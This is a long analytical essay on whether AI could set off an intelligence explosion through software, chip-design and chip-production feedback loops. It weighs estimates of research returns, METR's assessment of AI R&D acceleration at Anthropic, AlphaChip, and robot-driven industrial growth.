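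In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. If companies switch readily to whichever input has become cheaper, the two are substitutes. Labour and compute were substitutes in the baseline specification, which uses the raw amount of experiment compute. A second specification took into account that the same chips can run fewer full-size experiments as frontier models grow, and it found that the two were complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with the size of training runs.

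Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that algorithmic progress also lets experiments use less computation. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This works well if small experiments predict the results of large ones well, but badly if researchers have to test an idea at close to the size of the laboratory's largest training run, because that run still takes the same chips for the same time. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the same unknown that separates Whitfill and Wu's two specifications.

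AI could also make better use of each experiment. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared human researchers with Claude on decisions in AI research. In April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Good judgement about what to try next saves computing time by avoiding some experiments, but the win rate doesn't measure how many.

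A laboratory could settle much of this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment would be expensive. They suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute are strong complements, doubling only one would achieve little.

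### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even with unlimited experiments, a fixed stock of chips could slow software progress, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency in the main phase of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort grew 3-fold a year, these rates imply an r of 0.8 at the frontier and 0.4 at small scale.

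Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 has no further effect until T also increases. An automated laboratory in this position could keep inventing better algorithms without getting better models, and the loop would stop because the AI doing the research would no longer improve. This limit would not show up in historical estimates of r, since they come from years in which training compute grew several-fold annually.

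The same authors offer a good reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs. A laboratory that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for methods that get more out of the same chips, and a laboratory short of chips could not have tested methods that need many more. If AI researchers had to work with fixed compute, they could look for methods that help under that limit, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Nobody has tested whether such methods are plentiful, so Gundlach's result weakens the case for fast progress on fixed chips but doesn't refute it.

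### The dispute over data

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from better data, which developers got by filtering training text and paying for better examples. If so, developers need a continuing supply of good data to keep improving software, and AI workers can't necessarily produce it by thinking. By contrast, Ho and colleagues had found in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the data it already has, which would make a data shortage less likely.

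The answer probably depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering gives a one-time boost, because the same bad text can be removed only once. They are more hopeful about data for the later stages of training, when models practise on tasks in environments that score their attempts. AI systems could help build those environments, and the software loop would then produce some of its own data.

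This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so progress could accelerate in a narrow set of abilities while others lag. That acceleration could sustain itself, because the loop requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. It might still stop if further progress depended on what Cunningham and colleagues call taste or vision, or on a breakthrough in how models learn in unfamiliar surroundings.

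### How strong is the loop now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated the loop's current strength, using the previous section's condition that the product of three terms must exceed 1. They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year. They measure the effect of efficiency on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying a model's training compute by 2.7 tends to raise its score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms raise it in the same way.

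If 6.5 points take a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, one point takes about 15% more. With returns to research of 1, making software 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort. So a one-point gain leads to another gain at least as large only if it raises research effort by 15% or more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

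They estimate the actual effect starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers, and one influential trial had found that AI slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A 4-fold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

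The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. If software improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But the 4-fold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR, the non-profit evaluator of AI systems where Cunningham works, found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold in its survey of technical workers. A 2-fold gain comes to about 4% a point. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

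The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

Their paper contains the parts of a second estimate, which doesn't rely on surveys. Older data on the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer suggest that one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much that adds to total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running them. For total effort to rise by the threshold of 15%, that share would have to be about half if a point is equivalent to 30% more AI researchers, and essentially all if it is equivalent to 15% more. No laboratory has published this share, but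 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it cannot have been above 1% at the start.

Spending more on AI agents that do research may also bring quickly diminishing returns. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 per 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The experiment covered a single narrow task that people had already optimised heavily, so it may understate what agents could do on newer problems.

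### The laboratories' figures and Naam's estimate

Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers merge each day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and found that all of them imply a gain of more than 2-fold in researchers' total output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

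The futurist Ramez Naam reads the laboratories' data much more sceptically. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham's terms, that would mean each index point now raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, or 1.3- to 1.6-fold over 16 points. That is well below what Anthropic's staff report and close to the lower end of METR's survey, so much of the disagreement is over how far to trust people's estimates of their own productivity.

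Naam's best evidence is about how much research AI can do without help. OpenAI reports that its models, working without help, succeeded 86% of the time on real internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person only about 15 minutes. METR had estimated this length at three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's standard coding tasks. Anthropic's chart of its own research shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none of them on its own.

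These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory alone. They are weaker evidence about how strong the software loop is, because an assistant that needs constant supervision can still double its supervisor's output. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much total research effort rises with capability, whoever directs the research, and supervision limits that effort only once the supervisors run out of time.

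### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop's current strength comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

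On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

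The result depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post, METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

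METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose chips and software each contributed half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume. If overall progress then doubled while the contribution from chips stayed the same, software progress roughly tripled.

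A speed-up of that size would not show that r is above 1. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout, so METR was not observing a loop on a fixed stock of chips. As the previous section explained, a loop with r below 1 also speeds up when AI begins to contribute, then settles at a new steady rate. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing whether each further gain in capability adds as much to the pace of research as the last one did.

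Anthropic employees' own reports seem to point to a very strong loop, but METR considers them very weak evidence, because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Spread over Cunningham's 16 points, a 12-fold gain is about 17% a point, just above the 15% threshold. However, the newest internal models presumably score more than 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the gain per point smaller.

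Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said he shares many of METR's conclusions.

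The redactions matter most for the objections about chips and data. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't use it to resolve the dispute over experiment compute.

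## What does AI-designed chip technology add?

If a shortage of computation holds back the software loop, AI could relieve the shortage by helping design better chips. Past research on chips has also had higher returns than past research on software. Before any adjustments, historical data give an r of about 5 for chips, compared with 0.8 to 3.5 for the four kinds of software in the previous section.

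### From a better design to more AI researchers

Suppose AI systems at a chip company design a chip that does twice as much computation as the current one and costs the same to make. They test it in simulation, and a fab starts making it on its existing production lines. Data centres install the chips, and an AI developer uses them to run more copies of its models or train better ones. The loop closes when some of this extra AI labour goes into designing the next chip. Forethought expects it to take months to bring a new technology into a fab and many more months to make a large stock of chips.

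Old chips also stay in service, which dilutes the improvement. Take the fleet from the first section, which has 100 units of computation and gains 50 more each year, and suppose every new chip is twice as good from now on.

| Years from now | Fleet with the old design | Fleet with the new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | 350 | 600 | 71% |
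| 10 | 600 | 1,100 | 83% |

The new design reaches the full 100% gain of a software doubling only when data centres retire the original chips.

A fast-growing fleet dilutes the improvement less. If the fleet would have grown 2.5-fold in the first year, which is about the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, the better design makes it 60% larger after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 84% larger after two. So the value of a better design depends partly on how many chips the fabs are making. Davidson (2023) modelled the lag between chip production and the installed stock in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and concluded in the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, that this lag makes takeoff slightly slower.

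### Design, process and equipment research

Chip designers at companies such as Nvidia and Google describe circuits in code, simulate them and check them with other software, so they find most mistakes before anyone makes a chip. They test physical chips at the end, when the fab returns the first samples.

An AI that designs chips can practise against a simulator, much as a programming AI practises against automated tests. Process and equipment research provide far less of this quick feedback. In process research, engineers at manufacturers such as TSMC adjust the hundreds of steps that turn a silicon wafer into chips, and they have to run real wafers through the line to see how many chips work. Equipment makers such as ASML have to build and test whole machines.

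Design is the easiest of these to automate, but it accounts for a small part of the research. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion on research and development in 2021, while Nvidia spent about $4 billion, not all of it on AI chips. Davidson thinks design research matters more in the short run, because designers can tailor chips to AI using existing manufacturing processes. Over longer periods, progress depends on the whole industry, and perhaps on materials science too. AI that could only design chips might therefore produce a burst of progress and then have to wait for a better manufacturing process.

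### Moore's law and an r of 5

The best long record of chip research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They compared growth in the number of transistors on a chip with growth in the research behind it. To measure research, they added up the relevant spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of high-skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

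By that measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The authors assume that the number of transistors grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, so it doubled every two years. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of 5.1. If λ is 1, as the authors assume, then β in the Jones equation is about 0.2. A lower λ would lower β in proportion and leave r unchanged, although the loop would accelerate less sharply.

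An r of 5 is consistent with the paper's argument that ideas are getting harder to find, because both findings follow from the same data. Keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in 1971, which is about four doublings of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same period. At that rate, each doubling of the technology takes about 15% more research than the one before, compared with 78% more at an r of 1.2.

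Chip researchers did not run out of ideas more slowly than other people, even though r is high for chips. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the percentage improvement per researcher, fell 6.8% a year for chips, compared with about 5% for crop yields and for the US economy as a whole. The r for chips is high because they improved much more in the same years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly because the industry was expanding its research so fast.

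The estimate also depends on whose research counts. The table divides the same 35% by four of the paper's measures of research growth.

| Research included | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | Annual growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow: each firm's spending weighted by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad: all spending by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
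| Intel only, narrow measure | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The figure for Intel is probably much too low. In 1971 Intel was a young company doing only 0.4% of the industry's research, so much of its later growth came from taking over work that others had been doing. Still, all four figures are well above 1.

### Two estimates that share their research data

Forethought takes its figure of 5 from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which measures progress differently. It compares growth in computation per dollar with growth in cumulative research spending. For GPUs, the graphics chips that became the standard hardware for AI, computation per dollar grew 28% a year from 2006 to 2022, while cumulative research spending grew 5.4% a year. That gives an r of 5.2.

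The two estimates are not independent, because Davidson took his data on research spending from Bloom and colleagues. He used one of their narrower categories, extended it beyond 2015 and adjusted it for inflation instead of wages. If the original data leave out an important part of the research, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The evidence on output is separate, since one estimate is based on transistor counts and the other on what buyers get for their money.

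The match between the two estimates, both about 5, is also partly a coincidence. With the narrow measure of research, the transistor data give 7.3, and Davidson's own long-run estimate for 1970 to 2018 is 6.7. His figure of 5.2 comes from a later period, when returns were lower. He estimates 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. It would be fairer to say that r was around 7 for most of the industry's history and has been between 4 and 5 more recently.

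Computation per dollar grew 61% a year in the earlier of those two periods and 23% in the later one. Research also grew more slowly in the later period, which would have cut growth in computation per dollar to about 38% even if r had stayed at 7.1. Slower research growth therefore explains roughly 60% of the slowdown, and worse returns explain the rest.

### Forethought's adjustments

An r of 5 reflects what all the industry's research inputs achieved together, but the loop depends on what AI labour alone could achieve. Davidson and colleagues therefore adjust r from 5 to 3, then to 6, and finally to about 4.

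The reduction to 3 assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, an unsourced figure. The other 40% is equipment, materials and everything else that AI researchers would not replace. If thinking and equipment can substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the exact share isn't critical, because it would have to fall to 20% to bring r down to 1. But if they are complements, multiplying by a share is the wrong calculation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a share of 60%, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise total research effort only 2.5-fold without more laboratories and test lines.

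The increase to 6 comes from counting better AI as well as more AI. With twice the computation, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and also train a more capable model. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run multiplies the useful output per unit of computation by between two and four. At the lower figure, doubling chip performance doubles total AI research output twice instead of once, which doubles r.

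This is the most generous step, and without it r stays at 3. It depends heavily on how much a more capable researcher is worth. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues in the previous section partly support it. In their data, 15% more effective compute raises a model's score by one point, and a point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. That works out to between one and about two doublings of output per doubling of computation, as Davidson estimated. However, the estimate of how many researchers a point is worth comes from older data, which may not hold for much stronger models.

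The authors then lower r to about 4 because researchers have already made the easier improvements. They don't show a calculation, but a cut of a third is plausible, since Davidson's estimates fell by about 40% from 1970–2008 to 2008–2018. They lower r again, by an unstated amount, in deference to experts who think the current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

They estimate a roughly 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. They give software about 50%, even though their central estimate of r for software is only slightly above 1. An r of 4 would justify much more than 65% if they fully trusted it, so they evidently think there is a substantial chance that the historical relationship will not carry over to AI researchers.

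That caution seems right. If we start from Davidson's 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, put the share of thinking at 40%, leave out the gain from more capable models and cut the result by a third, r is about 1.1. Each of those choices is defensible, and together they remove nearly all of the margin above 1.

Even a high r doesn't make the first improvement quick. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that if the growth of annual research spending rose from about 5% to 17%, computation per dollar would eventually grow 88% a year. It would take more than ten years to reach that rate, because each year's research adds only a little to the total already done.

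A sudden jump in effort would work much faster. At an r of 5.2, the next doubling of chip performance requires about 14% more cumulative research, which is roughly three years' work at the current pace. If AI raised annual research effort tenfold overnight and nobody duplicated anyone else's work, that research would take about four months, though fabs would still have to put the results into production.

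### Slower scaling, fabs and tools

Most of the data come from a period when manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, which has become harder. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth in transistor counts as constant up to 2014, and note that any slowdown would only strengthen their case that research productivity is falling. A slowdown would also lower r. Davidson replies that his model already makes r fall as chips approach physical limits, and that progress under a new kind of computing technology could be faster. He did not investigate any particular replacement, so that possibility is more a reason for uncertainty than for optimism.

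Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, well above the 32% a year that GPUs averaged from 2006 to 2022 (Davidson's 28%, converted from continuous growth). But if smaller transistors contribute less, designers have to contribute more, and the returns to their work may be lower than the returns for the industry as a whole. Nvidia's research spending grew about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If its designers were responsible for all the improvement in GPUs, r would be 28 divided by 14, or 2. That is too pessimistic, because Nvidia was growing from a small base and relied on other companies' manufacturing advances. But it does show how much the figure of 5 depends on dividing by the slow research growth of a large, mature industry.

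The other serious objection is that past researchers had fabs, tools and experiments to work with. The data include some of this equipment, because research budgets cover capital goods and materials as well as salaries, but much of it is missing. In the year the industry spent about $70 billion on research, it also invested about $130 billion in capital, mostly outside the research budget. New processes often need new fabs and machines, so some of the progress credited to research also depended on that investment.

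As a rough calculation, suppose 60% of the $70 billion paid for human thinking. That is $42 billion, or 21% of the $200 billion total. If capital investment had grown at the same rate as research and counted fully as a research input, r would fall from 5 to about 1.05, before any gain from more capable models. Counting all of it overstates its role in research, because most new fabs are built to make more chips and would be useful even if chip technology stopped improving. The true value of r is somewhere between 1 and 3, depending on how much chip technology could improve if the industry stopped building new kinds of fab. We can't estimate that from Davidson's data, because the industry kept building them throughout the period it covers.

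### AI in chip design so far

The longest-running example is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to place memory blocks and other large components on a chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, introduced the method and reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human engineers' layouts on power use, performance and area. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, a generation of Google's TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts.

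Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than ordinary tools. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested Google's released code in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, has criticised the original paper's methods and comparisons. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power than the original paper used.

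Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production, but weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative, because outsiders cannot run other tools on Google's confidential designs. Shortening the wires in some blocks by 6% also does not make the whole chip 6% better.

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and automated tests to select the best ones. Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the change was correct. But they also reported that standard tools later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip may be no better for it. AlphaEvolve's more valuable results belong to the software loop, including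 a change that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

Newer agents attempt much more of the design. The start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* (2026) that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours without human help. By the company's own comparison, the processor performs about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from around 2011. The agent used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no fab could make the chip from that layout. The result shows that AI can carry a simple design from start to finish, but gives little evidence about whether it can improve on Nvidia's best chips.

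Vendors make larger claims. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, said in 2026 that its ChipStack agent could make engineers up to ten times as productive at tasks such as writing and testing circuit code. Customers have reason to test the technology more soberly, and Nvidia researchers published one such test in 2025, with 783 design and checking problems written by hardware engineers. The best models of the time solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems at the first attempt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score is a poor guide to their current ability.

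Even if Cadence's figure is accurate, it applies to only some of the work. If writing and testing circuit code took 40% of a design project, doing it ten times as fast would shorten the project by 36%. The rest of the project includes choosing the architecture, laying out the chip and waiting for the fab to return samples.

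## What does producing more chips add?

Once engineers have a working chip design, a second factory can double the supply of computing power without any new discoveries. But making more chips takes far more physical work, from mining to plumbing, than improving software or chip designs. AI can increase chip production by bringing in money for more factories, getting more working chips out of existing ones, or controlling robots that build and run the whole supply chain. Only the robots would complete the fully automated loop that Forethought describes.

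### Revenue, yield and robots

The economic feedback loop, in which AI revenue pays for more chips and fabs, is already running. People do the construction, so the loop doesn't require better robots. Its strength depends on demand. If a company with twice as many chips earns twice as much, it can afford to double its orders. But if the extra computing power pushes down prices and revenue rises only 1.6-fold, orders grow more slowly than the stock of chips, and growth gradually slows.

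More spending can raise chip output quickly at first. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 chips of its H100 line in the first quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, a 14-fold increase in 18 months. Building a fab takes longer than that, so most of the increase must have come from fabs that were already built or under construction. In a boom, fabs can switch capacity from other products to AI chips, but only until AI chips fill all the suitable fabs.

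AI could also raise yield, the share of chips that work, and utilization, the share of time that machines are running. For example, software might detect that a machine is drifting out of adjustment before it spoils a batch. Manufacturers don't publish their yields. In a cost model of Nvidia's B200 chip, Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the logic dies work, most likely 60%, and that 65% to 95% of the modules survive packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory.

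With successive yields of 60% and 80%, 48% of the dies end up in a working module, so perfect yields would roughly double output. The gain would be 3.8-fold under the most pessimistic assumptions about current yields and 1.5-fold under the most optimistic. Improving yields can therefore give a valuable one-time increase in output but can't sustain a feedback loop.

Improving packaging is probably the better way to get that increase, because a failed package also destroys the memory inside it. Better logic dies would not help a company that had run out of memory to attach to them, but raising packaging yield from 80% to 95% would produce 19% more finished chips from the same supply of memory.

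If robots built and ran the whole supply chain, the size of the workforce would no longer limit either of these routes.

### More fabs and the stock of chips

If the world has 100 chips, and each year fabs make 40 and owners retire 20, the stock grows 20% in a year. Doubling output to 80 raises growth to 60%, but the new fabs take years to open. The table continues the example, assuming owners retire a fifth of their chips every year.

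| End of year | Output stays at 40 | Output is 80 from year 1 | Output is 80 from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| 2 | 136 | 208 | 136 |
| 3 | 149 | 246 | 149 |
| 4 | 159 | 277 | 199 |
| 5 | 167 | 302 | 239 |
| Eventually | 200 | 400 | 400 |

If the new fabs open at the start of the fourth year, the stock of chips grows 34% that year instead of 60%, because it is already larger by then. Growth slows in every column because output stays constant while more chips are retired as the stock grows. A single round of fab building doubles the eventual number of chips but has no lasting effect on the growth rate.

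For growth to continue, the extra chips have to lead to more fabs, so that output keeps up with the stock of chips in service. If fabs always made 40 chips a year for every 100 in service, the stock would keep growing at 20% a year. If they made 80, it would keep growing at 60%.

Retirements currently matter much less in the real world, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract them. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of the computing power ever sold. At 20% growth, they would make up about 40%.

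### Why twice as many robots build twice as much

Constant returns are much easier to argue for in production than in research, because a second fab makes a second set of chips, while a second research team may find the same answer as the first. If robots can make every input, including more robots, doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and growth is exponential even if technology doesn't improve. In the terms used for the other loops, r is 1, although here it measures returns to robots and machines as well as to thinking.

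Any improvement in robot technology pushes r above 1, and some improvement is likely because more robots make more chips, which can run more AI researchers. Suppose the first doubling of the robot population takes a year and every doubling makes robots 10% more productive. Then r is about 1.14, the first ten doublings take 6.8 years instead of ten, and the eleventh takes 39% as long as the first.

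Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 80% chance that the chip production loop could sustain acceleration by itself, higher than for either of the other two loops. With all three running, they put the chance at about 90%. As before, they set aside regulation and other human obstacles.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how long the first doubling takes. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy could expand by reinvesting its own products, assuming that robots do all the work.

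With American production methods from 2017, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more machines would be pointless without workers to run them.

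Binder's calculation is better evidence for fast growth than for acceleration. It holds technology fixed, and it assumes that doubling every input doubles output, so it can't test that assumption. Industry averages can also hide a shortage of something very specialised. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and a table of 402 industries doesn't show how quickly robots could learn to copy the machines.

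The number of AI chips sold is already growing at almost the same rate, about 1.8-fold a year, or a doubling every 14 months. Chip companies can manage this with human labour because they are drawing workers, electricity and factory space from a much larger economy, but they can't do so indefinitely. Robots might therefore do more at first to prolong the current growth than to speed it up. Forethought describes a plausible scenario in which a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and later becomes extremely fast.

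### Materials, energy, land and people

Robots can't make more ore deposits. If each tonne of ore takes more and more work to mine, doubling the number of robots will less than double output. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Binder's argument for the early doublings doesn't depend on innovation, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if mining became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by only about 9%. This argument covers ore that becomes more expensive, but not a material that nobody can get in time at any price.

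Energy is a bigger constraint. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several-fold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but the damage to the climate would limit how much could be burned. At today's costs, an economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double. The energy available on Earth would eventually limit the number of chips too, though after many more doublings.

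Land is fixed too, and with today's factory layouts, a thousand-fold increase in production would need a thousand times the space. But land is a small input to most manufacturing. If fixed inputs supplied 5% of production, doubling everything else would raise output 1.93-fold, and a 3.5% improvement in technology would bring that to a full doubling.

Work that robots still can't do could also limit production. Binder argues that if people have to do one task in 20, workers who no longer have to do the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works well for ordinary construction work but is weaker for jobs that take years to learn, such as repairing lithography machines, because former warehouse workers wouldn't quickly become repair technicians. AI could help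 by giving less experienced workers expert instructions. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an early phase in which AI directs human labour, before robots can reproduce without human help.

None of these limits seems likely to stop the loop in its first few doublings, although several could slow it. They matter more to the claim that growth will accelerate, because if r is only slightly above 1, a small rise in the cost of materials or energy could cancel the gains from better robots.

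### Why the loop starts last

The 80% estimate covers what happens once AI and robots can do all the work, not how soon they will be able to. A coding system can help with software research before robots are good at physical work, but the fully automated production loop needs machines that can handle cables, pour concrete, repair pumps and do everything else in the supply chain.

How long that takes depends partly on whether robotics is mainly a problem of intelligence. Binder thinks it is. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and remotely controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. These machines lacked a cheap and competent controller, which AI could now provide. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics isn't just an intelligence problem, and criticizes predictions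 of fast progress for rarely specifying what needs to be solved. Remote control is decent evidence for Binder's view, because it shows what existing hardware can do under human control. But people used it mainly where nobody could go in person, so it doesn't show that the machines could match a human worker's speed or cost across a whole construction site.

Even a very good robot design still has to be manufactured in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that demand would be nearly unlimited if robots could replace manual workers cheaply, but that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software. They therefore look at how long it takes to build factories and how many components suppliers can deliver.

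Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour. Such a quick return is a strong reason to build robot factories, but building the next robot could take much longer than six weeks. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

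### Better chips, cheaper manufacture or lower margins

The production loop is harder to measure because price changes don't show where an improvement came from. Computation per dollar can rise when chips get better, when factories make them more cheaply, or when sellers accept less profit.

For example, Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and treats its performance as unchanged. The chip's inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose about 25% between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, with no improvement in its technology.

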